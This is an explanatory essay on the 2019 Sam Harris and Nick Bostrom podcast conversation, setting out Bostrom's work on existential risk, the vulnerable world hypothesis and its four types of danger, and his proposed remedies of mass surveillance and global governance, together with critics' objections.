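# Sam Harris and Nick Bostrom on Existential Risk and the Vulnerable World Hypothesis

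## The 2019 conversation and the idea of existential risk

On 18 March 2019, the American neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris released *Will We Destroy the Future?*, episode 151 of his podcast Making Sense. His guest was Nick Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher who was then a professor at Oxford and director of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre he had founded there. They discussed existential risk, the chance that humanity dies out, or survives but permanently loses the prospect of a good future.

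Harris has a philosophy degree from Stanford and a doctorate in neuroscience from UCLA, and has written books on religion, morality and free will. He built the conversation around three of Bostrom's papers. The episode centres on "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which likens invention to drawing balls from an urn that may hold a fatal one. "Are you living in a computer simulation?" (2003) sets out the simulation argument, and "Where Are They?" (2008) explains why Bostrom hopes the search for extraterrestrial life finds nothing.

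Artificial intelligence is mostly in the background of the conversation, which may surprise anyone who knows Bostrom from *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book on machines more intelligent than people. Harris said his own views on AI came largely from that book, so he left the subject for the end, if time allowed.

The conversation exists in several slightly different versions. Harris made about 33 minutes of it free to non-subscribers. Making Sense published a full release, *Will We Destroy the Future?* (2023), on 20 November 2023. It runs 93 minutes and carries a warning that re-released episodes may differ from the originals. The audiobook edition, Harris's *Will We Destroy The Future?*, is almost ten minutes longer, so the 2023 release may well have lost something. The conversation also appears as a chapter in Harris's book *Making Sense* (2020). Harris revised the conversations for print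 with "many small amendments and clarifications", according to Publishers Weekly's review of *Making Sense* (2020), so the chapter is a poor guide to the speakers' exact words. The filmmaker Jay Shapiro used excerpts in Making Sense's April 2023 compilation on existential threats, where Bostrom talks about DNA synthesis in the hands of malicious people.

### What counts as an existential risk

Bostrom had introduced the concept of existential risk at the start of the 2000s. His *Existential Risks* (2002) defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

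Bostrom's definition classifies disasters by scope and intensity. Scope is how many people a disaster affects, and can be personal, local or global. Intensity is either endurable or terminal. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Bostrom excluded a Nazi-style Reich that lasts a decade and a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, because humanity as a whole could eventually recover from either.

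The second half of the definition widens the category again to include outcomes in which people survive but lose their future. One of Bostrom's examples is a world government that uses advanced surveillance or mind control to secure itself against revolt, then permanently holds back human development. He thought this kind of outcome less likely than sudden extinction. Surveillance comes up again later in the conversation, this time as a protection.

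In this framework, probability means the best judgment available at the time. Some of the physicists who built the first atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but Bostrom counts the 1945 test as the first man-made existential risk because nobody could be certain beforehand. In 2002 he wrote that putting the chance of an existential disaster below 25% would be "misguided", though he gave no deadline. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he reported that people who had studied the question typically gave 10 to 20% for the present century, and he conceded that such figures rely heavily on subjective judgment. There are no past cases to calibrate these estimates against, so they are best read as a sign of how seriously informed people take the problem.

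### Why so few people work on it

In their opening exchange, Harris and Bostrom offered two explanations for why existential risk is neglected despite the high stakes. Bostrom drew his from economics, describing protection from extinction as an extreme case of a public good. A public good, such as a lighthouse, benefits people whether or not they paid for it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. Markets undersupply such goods because everyone can wait for somebody else to pay. A country that makes a civilization-ending pandemic less likely bears the whole cost but gets only a small share of the benefit, because every other country becomes safer too. Most of the beneficiaries have not been born, so they cannot buy protection or vote for it.

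*Existential Risks*, Bostrom's original paper, contained the public-good argument. Because the threat is global, Bostrom also concluded there that respect for national sovereignty is no legitimate excuse for failing to act against a major existential risk. An early form of his later case for global governance therefore appeared seventeen years before the episode.

Undersupplied goods do sometimes get provided. Governments agreed, for example, to phase out the chemicals that were thinning the ozone layer, even though later generations will get most of the benefit. But scientists could measure that damage while it was happening, and extinction gives no such feedback. Bostrom emphasizes this in his 2002 paper. He argues that people learned to handle fires, epidemics and car accidents by trial and error, which can't work for existential risks because nobody would get a second try.

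The other explanation was psychological. The psychologist Paul Slovic found that people care less as the number of victims grows. An appeal for a single child moves people the most. Adding a second child tends to weaken the response, although the need has doubled, and a statistic about millions moves people even less. Nobody defends this on reflection, which is why it was treated in the conversation as a moral illusion, like an optical one.

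Slovic's subjects were responding to people in need now, but it seems fair to extend the result to billions of hypothetical descendants, since future people can't be identified as individuals at all. The two explanations also call for different remedies, because even if everyone overcame the illusion, each government would still have a reason to let the others pay.

### The arithmetic

Harris and Bostrom then discussed the calculation that has made existential risk a major topic in ethics. On a utilitarian view, where the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, cutting the risk of extinction by a thousandth of a percentage point does more good than curing cancer.

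This claim follows from a short calculation in the 2013 paper. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time, there could be 10¹⁸ years of human life, or about 10¹⁶ lives of a century each. Reducing existential risk by a thousandth of a percentage point, or one part in 100,000, would then have an expected gain of 10¹¹ lives, a hundred billion. Cancer kills roughly ten million people a year, so it would take ten thousand years to kill that many at the same rate.

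Bostrom regards the billion-year Earth as the conservative case. If our descendants spread through space and run minds on computers, he gets a lower bound of 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. He argues that even if this figure has only a 1% chance of being right, reducing the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. His own inputs yield a result ten billion times larger than the one he printed. It is slightly unnerving that an error this large makes no difference to the argument, because it shows that the conclusion depends entirely on the premises.

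The 2013 paper lists those premises: lives usually have positive value, two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and a life's value doesn't depend on when it takes place or whether the person already exists. The conclusion depends mostly on the last premise. If we count only the people alive in 2019, about 7.7 billion, the same thousandth of a percentage point saves 77,000 lives in expectation, which is how many cancer kills in about three days. Curing cancer would then save far more lives. The comparison is also hard to apply in practice, because somebody has to know that a given project lowers the risk by one part in 100,000, and Bostrom accepts that the most likely sources of risk are too speculative for precise probabilities.

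### Harris's complications

Harris questioned whether counting future lives is a good way to measure the future's value, because suffering seems to be worse than happiness is good. Few people would accept an hour of the worst agony in exchange for an hour of the greatest bliss. If that asymmetry is real, the count overstates the future's value, and a sufficiently miserable future could have negative value.

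Bostrom's papers allow for this. In the 2002 paper, he says that defining extinction as a disaster assumes that being alive is not worse than not existing. If it were worse, extinction would not belong on the list. In the 2013 paper, he argues that future lives could be much better than today's, which disease, poverty and injustice often spoil. That is a reasonable answer for someone who thinks the bad parts of life are largely fixable, but it won't persuade someone who believes that no amount of pleasure can make up for the worst suffering.

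Harris also raised the complication that extinction leaves no one bereaved. An ordinary death is terrible partly because the survivors have to live with the loss. If everyone died painlessly in their sleep tonight, no one would be left to miss anything, and it would be oddly hard to say who had been harmed.

Bostrom locates the harm of an existential catastrophe in the future it prevents. In the 2013 paper he borrows a comparison from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people see the biggest difference between peace and the 99% war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far bigger, since survivors could rebuild and civilization might have a billion years ahead of it. The example shows that grief cannot be the only harm that matters, because the 99% war leaves far more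 mourners than the total one. It doesn't prove that unlived lives count as losses, and a reader who denies that they do will say that the last 1% of deaths are no worse than any other 1%.

Bostrom declines to call himself a utilitarian, though given all this, listeners could easily take him for one. Working out what follows from a theory is different from believing it, and in the 2013 paper he says explicitly that he will not settle which theory of value is correct. The paper's central rule, which he calls "maxipok," is to maximize the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He describes even this as a rule of thumb, because there are moral ends besides survival.

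Bostrom proposes a "moral parliament" instead. A person who is unsure which ethical theory is right imagines an assembly in which each theory holds seats in proportion to how plausible that person finds it, and the delegates bargain with each other. A utilitarian delegation might care enormously about the far future and very little about promises, so it can give way to the delegates who defend promise-keeping in return for their support on reducing existential risk.

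The parliamentary model makes very large numbers less decisive. Under a plain expected-value calculation, any theory that claims 10⁵² lives are at stake outweighs all its rivals, however doubtful it is. In the parliament, a theory's seats depend on its credibility, regardless of how many lives it claims are at stake. The model leaves a lot unsettled, including how to assign the seats and what rules govern the bargaining. But it allows Bostrom's approach to give liberty and privacy more than negligible weight alongside survival.

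### Is humanity near its end?

Harris and Bostrom also discussed three arguments that bear on humanity's prospects. The arguments start from general facts about where people find themselves in time and space, and don't examine any particular danger.

The simulation argument starts from the premise that an advanced civilization would have the computing power to run enormous numbers of detailed simulations of its ancestors, with conscious people inside them. Suppose that one civilization in a thousand survives long enough to do so, that one in a thousand of the survivors chooses to, and that each of those runs a billion simulations. Simulated histories would then outnumber real ones by a thousand to one. We are almost certainly simulated unless one of the first two fractions is practically zero, which would mean that either almost no civilization survives that long or almost none that does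 is interested in running simulations. Only the first possibility is bad news about survival, and the argument by itself doesn't favour it. Even that possibility wouldn't mean extinction is close because, as Bostrom points out, humanity might stay near its present level of development for a very long time before dying out.

The Doomsday Argument, which other thinkers devised before Bostrom took it up, is based on birth order. Some 60 billion people have been born so far. Suppose the final total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion. If you think of yourself as a random draw from everyone who will ever live, you are a thousand times more likely to be among the first 60 billion if the total is 200 billion. Someone who initially gave the smaller total a 1% chance should therefore raise that to about 91%. A critic in the London Review of Books' *apocalypse not just now* called this a "probabilistic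 illusion" and observed that the reasoning would give the same result at any point in history. Bostrom takes the logic more seriously, but he too thinks it is a mistake to apply it to humanity's actual situation, because some of the conditions it needs do not hold.

The Great Filter argument starts from the fact that the galaxy has a great many planets but no visible civilizations, so at least one step between a lifeless planet and a space-colonizing species must be extraordinarily improbable. If that step is behind us, perhaps in the origin of life or of complex cells, humanity has already passed it. If it is ahead, nearly every civilization that reaches our stage fails to get much further. This is why Bostrom hopes that Mars is sterile. Reason's *No ETs Is Good News for Humanity's Future?* explains that if life arose independently twice in one solar system, it must have arisen millions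 of times across the galaxy, which would make an early filter less plausible. Bostrom's 2002 paper judged that the evidence from biology fits a filter in the past, so the lack of visible civilizations proves little for now. But it also raised the possibility that almost every civilization destroys itself on reaching a certain level of technology. The cause would have to destroy careful civilizations as well as reckless ones, which is a much stronger requirement than being dangerous in the hands of a few bad governments.

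## The vulnerable world hypothesis and its four kinds of danger

Bostrom uses the term "black ball" for a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The journal Global Policy published his paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, in November 2019, eight months after his conversation with Harris. The two men were discussing a draft, which was public by 16 November 2018, when the economist Robin Hanson posted a reply, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018).

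The AI Alignment Forum's *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* traces this worry to Bertrand Russell, who asked the House of Lords in 1945 whether a scientific society can survive or must "inevitably bring itself to destruction". Russell was thinking of nuclear war, whereas Bostrom asks the same question about inventions in general.

### The urn and the formal claim

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is an idea, discovery or invention. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put balls back, so if the urn contains a black one and they keep drawing, somebody will eventually pull it out. Bostrom attributes our survival so far to luck rather than careful policy. The closest precedents he finds are cases where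 one society's inventions destroyed another, as European ships and weapons did in much of the Americas and Australia.

The formal hypothesis is that if technological development continues, civilization will at some point acquire capabilities that make its devastation "extremely likely", unless it "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition".

That last phrase is Bostrom's name for today's world order, which has three features:

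- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing illegal acts, even acts that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- No reliable mechanism exists for solving coordination problems between states, particularly when vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have a wide range of motives. Many pursue money, power or comfort, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would act to destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

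Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" to mean the lack of any authority above states. Bostrom adds "anarchy at the bottom," meaning that states can't fully control what individuals do. Some murders happen even in well-run countries, and a society can survive this as long as one murderer can kill only a few people.

Devastation means harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. With 8 billion people alive, that would be 1.2 billion deaths. As a share of population, this is more than double the toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu combined. World GDP fell by at most 15% in the Great Depression.

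This bar is well short of extinction. Bostrom sets it there because he wants to know when a disaster would be bad enough to justify drastic prevention, and a billion deaths would surely be enough. But the enormous numbers of future lives he counts in his earlier papers wouldn't necessarily be lost in such a disaster, since the survivors might rebuild.

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. One reason to agree with him is that the hypothesis covers everything anyone might ever invent, so no run of harmless inventions could refute it. But because it has no time limit, it is a poor guide to how worried anyone should be this century.

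### Easy nukes

The simplest danger, which Bostrom labels Type-1, is a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual would almost certainly devastate civilization with it. His example begins in September 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only a metal object, two sheets of glass and an electric current.

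Szilard would want to keep this secret, but he could persuade his colleagues to stop publishing only by telling them why. If a government banned nuclear physics, many graduate students would be expelled, and some would work out the reason. Scientists abroad would make the discovery independently. Once a few cities had been destroyed, governments might try to confiscate the ingredients, but there would still be broken glass everywhere. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities, live without glass or electricity, and face execution on the spot for possessing banned materials. In his pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build them anymore.

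Harris asked why nuclear weapons that were easy to make would necessarily end civilization. Bostrom answered that calling this a "foregone conclusion" was too strong, and that the outcome depends on the parameters of the scenario.

In the paper, the danger depends mainly on how easy a weapon is to make and how much damage it does. If anyone could make a portable hydrogen bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, civilization would clearly be vulnerable. If it took five semi-skilled people a year to make one bulky device of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, and civilization might not count as vulnerable. But if the same five people could spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years.

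The damage is roughly the number of people willing to attack, times the fraction who succeed, times the harm done by each attack. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. In a world of 8 billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. If all of them succeeded, each attack would have to kill an average of 150,000 people, close to the higher estimates of the death toll at Hiroshima, to reach the threshold of 1.2 billion deaths. If only one in ten succeeded, each attack would have to kill 1.5 million. The economic threshold might well be reached first, because people would flee the cities long before the last bomb went off.

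Bostrom doesn't base the one-in-a-million figure on a count or survey. He argues that people are so diverse that a large enough population will include somebody motivated by ideology, revenge, extortion, delusion or curiosity. He also notes that al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons. This is good evidence that the residual isn't empty, but it doesn't help much in estimating how large the residual is.

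A sceptic can reply that very few people want mass destruction, and that fewer still could carry it out. Most terrorists want something else, such as territory or a change of policy, so governments can bargain with them. Those who want destruction for its own sake are probably less competent. Terrible attacks already seem feasible but seldom happen, so they may be harder than they look, or existing precautions may work better than we think.

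Bostrom replies that shrinking the residual helps less than one would expect. Suppose a new technology lets an average person kill at least a million people. He treats death tolls per attacker of a million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion and everyone as about equally likely. The number of attackers needed then ranges over nearly four orders of magnitude. Halving the residual matters only if the number needed lies between the residual's old and new sizes, which covers about 8% of that range on a logarithmic scale. Bostrom estimates that halving it would cut the risk by 5 or 10%. Even if he has overestimated the residual tenfold, correcting the error would rule out only about a quarter of the range.

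I think this is a strong reply to anyone who accepts that such a technology is coming, but it gives no reason to believe that one is coming.

Biotechnology is the most obvious candidate. Harris worried about people someday having DNA printers at home, which would assemble genetic material from a digital file. Bostrom would rather have a few providers make DNA to order and screen their customers' requests. He recommends the same in the paper, where he doubts that the benefits of amateur bioengineering ("glow-in-the-dark house plants?") are worth spreading the tools so widely. Governments could then intervene through those providers, but only against weapons that require made-to-order DNA.

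### Safe first strike

Type-2a dangers arise when powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do it, even if no one is mad or malicious.

The Cold War came fairly close to this. The superpowers' arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986. Most nuclear strategists think the standoff was reasonably stable because, from the mid-1960s, each side could expect to have enough weapons left after a surprise attack to strike back. Submarines were especially useful because they were hard to find.

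Bostrom imagines that submarines had been easy to track, that each nuclear explosion had destroyed other warheads over a wider radius, and that missile launches had been very hard to detect. Whichever side struck first would then have suffered relatively little damage. Even a government that did not want war would have had a reason to attack, because it would have feared that the other side was reasoning the same way.

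The first of those changes may not be entirely hypothetical. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who recalled a period when the Americans knew exactly where the Soviet submarines were.

Harris and Bostrom also discussed deterrence and arms bans that nobody can verify. Deterrence depends on an opponent who has something to lose, so it does little against people willing to die. Between states, it works only as long as retaliation is assured. A ban could in principle remove the weapons, but if inspectors can't detect cheating, every government has to assume its rivals might cheat. Nuclear weapons are relatively easy to police because they need rare materials and large facilities. A weapon that someone could make in an ordinary laboratory would be much harder to ban.

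### How lucky was the Cold War?

Bostrom's claim that we have "just been lucky" depends partly on how likely nuclear war was. President Kennedy later put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. In a 2013 study, Lundgren used a dataset of near misses to estimate that the superpowers had a less than 50% chance of getting through the Cold War without a nuclear war. The international relations scholars Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, however, hold that the probability of nuclear war was very low throughout.

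The absence of war does little to settle this. If peace had a 50% chance under one theory and a 99% chance under another, the peaceful outcome favours the second by only about two to one. Kennedy had inside knowledge, but his figure is still one man's impression. Near misses are better evidence because there are more of them. However, someone has to judge how close each one came to war, and an incident that stopped short of war can also be a sign that the safeguards worked.

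Bostrom doesn't need to win this argument, because his hypothesis concerns what a worse technology would do. Waltz credited nuclear deterrence with keeping the peace, and a safe first strike would remove that protection. Mueller's view is more awkward for Bostrom. Mueller thinks leaders who remembered the Second World War had little desire to fight another, with or without nuclear weapons. If he is right, bad incentives may be less dangerous than they seem in theory.

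### Worse global warming

Some dangers come from millions of people doing slightly harmful things. Bostrom calls these Type-2b, and his example is a version of climate change in which the planet is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases. The world would face 15 or 20°C of warming by 2100 instead of about 3°C. Fossil fuels might also have been cheaper and more abundant, and clean energy harder to develop.

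Bostrom concedes in a note that complex life might never have evolved on a planet that sensitive to carbon dioxide, so he suggests a more realistic alternative involving chlorofluorocarbons, the industrial chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. They are also powerful greenhouse gases, and industry could have found far more uses for them before anyone noticed a delayed effect on the climate.

The incentive needn't be large. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person a small fraction of their annual income but devastates civilization if half the world takes it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1% would tempt half of humanity, which he considers consistent with how little most people give to global charities. He also admits that people might sacrifice more to avoid causing harm than to do good. Still, nobody in this scenario has to want a disaster or even be unusually selfish.

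### Accidents

The last category, Type-0, covers technologies with a hidden risk, whose discovery by default leads to accidental devastation. Physicists were right that the 1945 atomic test would not ignite the atmosphere. In 1954, however, they underestimated the yield of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test. They predicted 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, and measured 15. The bomb contained two forms of lithium, and they had assumed that only lithium-6 would contribute to the reaction, but lithium-7 contributed even more. Fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

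Bostrom says it was lucky that the calculation the scientists got wrong was the one about lithium. If the atmosphere had been flammable, and if that had been as easy to overlook as the role of lithium-7, life on Earth would have ended in 1945, a scenario he calls "Castle Bravissimo".

This example mixes accident with rivalry, though. Suppose the physicists had found a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere and had needed ten more years to rule it out. They might have gone ahead anyway, for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. Bostrom would count that as a Type-2a danger, because rivalry would have pushed them into taking a risk that nobody wanted. He reserves Type-0 for cases where even well-coordinated decision-makers would proceed because they had misjudged the risk. His clearer Type-0 example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly turns ordinary matter into "strange matter" and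 destroys the planet. Physicists consider the chance negligible, but the more likely problem is a mistake in their analysis.

### A race to superintelligence

Bostrom writes in the paper's note 29 that a race to build artificial superintelligence could be a real-world Type-2a case. The leading developer might have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing its lead to a competitor who will take bigger risks. As with the atomic bomb, each developer could prefer that everyone wait and still decide to go first.

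The classification depends on what causes the disaster. If all the developers cooperated but misjudged the danger, the disaster would be Type-0 by Bostrom's definition. If someone released a tool that let any user create a plague, the resulting disaster would be Type-1.

In another note he considers rulers who might kill much of their own population to keep power or gain resources. Today that would usually provoke revolts and wreck the economy, but an AI police force and robot workers could remove both obstacles. He adds that the technology would probably weaken the motive, since such a ruler would already be secure and rich.

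### Do the premises hold?

One argument against the existence of black balls is that if destruction on that scale were easy, it would already have happened by chance, and nobody would be here to discuss it. The physicist Michael Nielsen answers this in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023). Matter can be arranged in so many ways that random natural processes have tried only a tiny fraction of them in billions of years, but people who understand the underlying science can search deliberately.

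Nielsen illustrates this with an imaginary planet that has a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains with a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide normally smothers fires, so the inhabitants might never have seen one. But magnesium burns hot enough to break carbon dioxide apart and keep burning with the oxygen this releases. Once the inhabitants learned enough chemistry to make some oxygen and a strong spark, any of them could set the whole landscape alight. The example shows that a world can be vulnerable without anyone suspecting it, but no one knows whether Earth is such a world.

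Hanson asked for evidence that small groups can do more and more damage. Many people in technology were saying so, but he had yet to see anyone show it with data over time. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people than one could 2,000 years ago. He also quoted Anders Sandberg, whom Bostrom thanks in the paper for his comments. Sandberg had found that the lethality of weapons rose spectacularly up to the hydrogen bomb, but that a nuclear weapon was about as lethal per dollar as an AK-47, and that the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

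This is the best empirical objection to the Type-1 case, and it should lower anyone's estimate of how soon a black ball will turn up. It can't rule one out, because a black ball could arrive as a sudden jump. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, predicted "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off. Past trends in explosives would have supported his prediction.

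Hanson also worried that "bad cases make bad law". Unlikely but extreme scenarios can support either more government or less, and it may be very hard to weigh them against each other.

Another objection is that technological development need not continue. This does not refute the hypothesis, which only describes what happens if development does continue. Bostrom considers a general halt hopeless as a solution because he defines technology so broadly, including ideas and ways of organizing people, that a halt would mean stopping almost all invention everywhere. Permanent stagnation would also count as an existential catastrophe in his terms. He does favour giving up particular lines of work, such as cheaper ways to enrich uranium with lasers. That seems right, but he says little about how much more a determined world could give up without ending all invention.

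A commenter in the online discussion *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom* also criticised the urn image for making disaster look inevitable, as though each ball's colour were fixed in advance. Some inventions change how dangerous later ones are. A century of medical progress, for example, has made a man-made pandemic less dangerous than it would once have been. Nielsen makes the related point that a pathogen's effect depends on the immunity people already have. Bostrom accepts that the image is too simple. His formal definition allows a vulnerability to close when protection becomes affordable, so much depends on which inventions come first.

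In the same discussion, David Manheim introduced his rival "fragile world hypothesis", which he published in the peer-reviewed journal Futures in 2020. Manheim argues that a certain kind of complexity can itself create risk, because failures in different systems interact in ways that nobody can specify beforehand. If he is right, a civilization could collapse even if it drew only gray balls.

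## The proposed remedies: mass surveillance and global governance

A vulnerable world isn't necessarily a doomed one. Bostrom's hypothesis predicts devastation only if technology keeps developing and the semi-anarchic default condition persists, so changing either one could in principle prevent it. He calls this stabilization and considers four ways to achieve it:

- Restrict technological development.
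- Change people's motives, so that fewer of them would use a dangerous technology.
- Give states the power to stop almost anyone before they commit a gravely illegal act (preventive policing).
- Create a reliable way to make states cooperate, even where vital security interests are at stake (global governance).

Bostrom thinks restricting technology and changing people's motives would help only a little. He concludes that civilization would need both preventive policing and global governance to be safe from most black balls. That could mean watching everyone all the time, under an authority that can overrule any government.

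Harris called the remedies "fairly startling" in the free part of the episode, and Making Sense lists the possible need for "turnkey totalitarianism" among the topics. His questions about it aren't in the free part but are available in the full release or the book. The objections below come from other people, and Harris may not share them.

### Steering technology

Bostrom dismisses a general halt to invention and puts more hope in differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Even if people eventually invent everything that can be invented, the order matters, because a defence is most useful if it arrives before the weapon. Bostrom would discourage work on bioweapons and on geoengineering that would let any individual alter the climate. He would speed up disease monitoring and tools for detecting secret weapons programmes.

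Scientists sometimes defend risky work by saying that somebody else would do it anyway. Bostrom replies that if their work didn't bring the discovery forward, it would be a waste of effort. Even a month's delay could matter if a technology poses a serious risk every month until defences are ready. But delay helps only temporarily if defence stays harder than attack.

Steering also requires knowing which research is dangerous. In a 2019 TED interview, transcribed on the subtitling site Amara, Bostrom told the host, Chris Anderson, that we can't foresee where basic discoveries will lead. The astronomer Milan Ćirković is more optimistic in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*. He wants researchers to map possible technologies, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, and find the black balls before anyone draws them. They could use expert surveys, patent analysis and computer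 models. He compares them to a mechanic, who can fix a car without knowing every part because he has a good rough idea of how it works and what tends to fail.

But mechanics have seen many broken cars, and nobody has seen a black ball. Publishing a good map would also be risky, because it would show the apocalyptic residual where to look. Bostrom warns that risk assessment can increase risk in this way.

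Keeping discoveries secret has a poor record too. American agencies tried and failed to block strong encryption in the 1970s and 1980s, and a dispute over whether to publish bird flu research probably drew more attention to the research. Bostrom points out that this record may be misleading, since a successful cover-up wouldn't appear in it.

### Changing motives

Changing people's motives would probably do little to reduce the risk from easily made weapons of mass destruction. Bostrom estimates that even halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves, would reduce that risk by only 5 or 10%, because it helps only if the number of attackers needed to destroy civilization falls within a narrow range.

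Greater altruism has a similar problem when the danger comes from millions of ordinary people. Suppose half the population would do something harmful to save 1% of their income, and a heroic moral campaign raises the saving they would require to 2%. The campaign prevents disaster only if the actual saving is between 1 and 2%. Changing motives works better when few people have access to the technology. For example, laboratories could screen staff during the first years of a dangerous biological technique, and a nuclear standoff would be much less frightening if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

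Ćirković objects that the residual isn't a fixed group of people, because totalitarianism creates many of its members. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade Earth. If mass surveillance led to totalitarianism, it could produce more of the people it was supposed to stop.

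This is plausible, but a character in a novel is weak evidence, and Ćirković doesn't estimate how large the effect is. Bostrom's arithmetic also weakens Ćirković's argument, because if halving the residual does little to reduce the risk, doubling it should do little to increase it. By the same reasoning, Ćirković's own proposal to deradicalize potential attackers should do little to reduce the risk, though he defends it mainly as a way to buy time.

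### The High-tech Panopticon

Preventive policing would have to catch people while they were still preparing an attack. To show what this might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". The original Panopticon was Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch any inmate at any time.

In Bostrom's version, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with microphones and cameras pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and AI software classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send police or a drone. People may take off the tag only where other sensors can watch them, which includes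 most buildings and vehicles. The authorities would not need to break anyone's encryption, because they could look at the person's screen.

The system has some protections for privacy. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them, and both people and AI watch the officers for abuse. In a note, Bostrom suggests that the software could instead send anonymized footage to 100 random citizens, and pass it to the authorities only if at least ten of them thought it deserved a closer look. He says the Orwellian name is intentional, as a reminder of how else such a system could be used.

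Bostrom also argues that global surveillance may soon be affordable. If the cost fell to around $140 per person per year, he writes, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of world GDP. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the total would be about $1.08 trillion. World GDP that year was roughly $88 trillion at market exchange rates, which makes the cost about 1.2%. Adjusted for purchasing power, which allows for lower prices in poorer countries, GDP was roughly $130 trillion, and the cost would be about 0.8%.

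So the claim is true on one measure and slightly false on the other. Market rates seem fairer for cameras and chips, which countries buy at world prices, and purchasing power seems fairer for the wages of local officers. The difference hardly matters to Bostrom's argument, though, because $140 is a hypothetical price and he doesn't estimate the system's actual cost.

The system's feasibility would depend heavily on how often it raised false alarms. If an officer needed five minutes to check each one and worked 2,000 hours a year, one false alarm per person per year would require about 320,000 officers worldwide, which is manageable. One per person per day would require 117 million officers, and paying each of them $9,200 a year would use up the whole budget, leaving nothing for cameras.

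Bostrom expects the system to save money overall by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes. But the rest of his case supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly opposes, and ordinary crimes include acts people disagree about, such as drug use. A government already using the tags to catch drug users could start looking for protesters at very little extra cost.

People might accept all this gradually, because each new form of monitoring was convenient, or suddenly, because they were terrified. Bostrom thinks that after weapons had destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If one person in a million were a plotter, that could mean imprisoning 800,000 innocent people worldwide. As a more lenient alternative, he suggests that governments could make people on a watch list wear the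 tags.

### Controlling states

Watching individuals does little good when governments have a reason to attack. Even with perfect control of their own citizens, the United States and the Soviet Union could have destroyed each other during the Cold War. Bostrom thinks better domestic surveillance might even make this danger worse, because the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that were very good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda. But surveillance might also make arms treaties easier to verify, and he leaves open which effect would be larger.

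This is why he also wants global governance. An authority able to enforce its decisions could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons, and it could send inspectors wherever it needed to. It might keep some weapons itself in case anyone cheated.

Some dangers would require both remedies. If a single person could release a pathogen that killed billions, one country without adequate controls would endanger everyone else. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, even if the country is otherwise well governed and refuses surveillance only because its constitution protects privacy. Mass surveillance would be less necessary for dealing with severe global warming, because emissions take time to build up and governments can punish polluters afterwards, but states would still need some way to stop each other from free-riding.

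Global governance in this sense doesn't have to be democratic, or even fully legitimate. Bostrom writes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would "theoretically be satisfactory" for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose stabilization on everyone else in an emergency. He doesn't discuss how dangerous reaching such dominance might be. Rivals who saw a state approaching it would have a strong reason to attack while they still could, which is very close to the safe-first-strike problem that global governance is supposed to solve.

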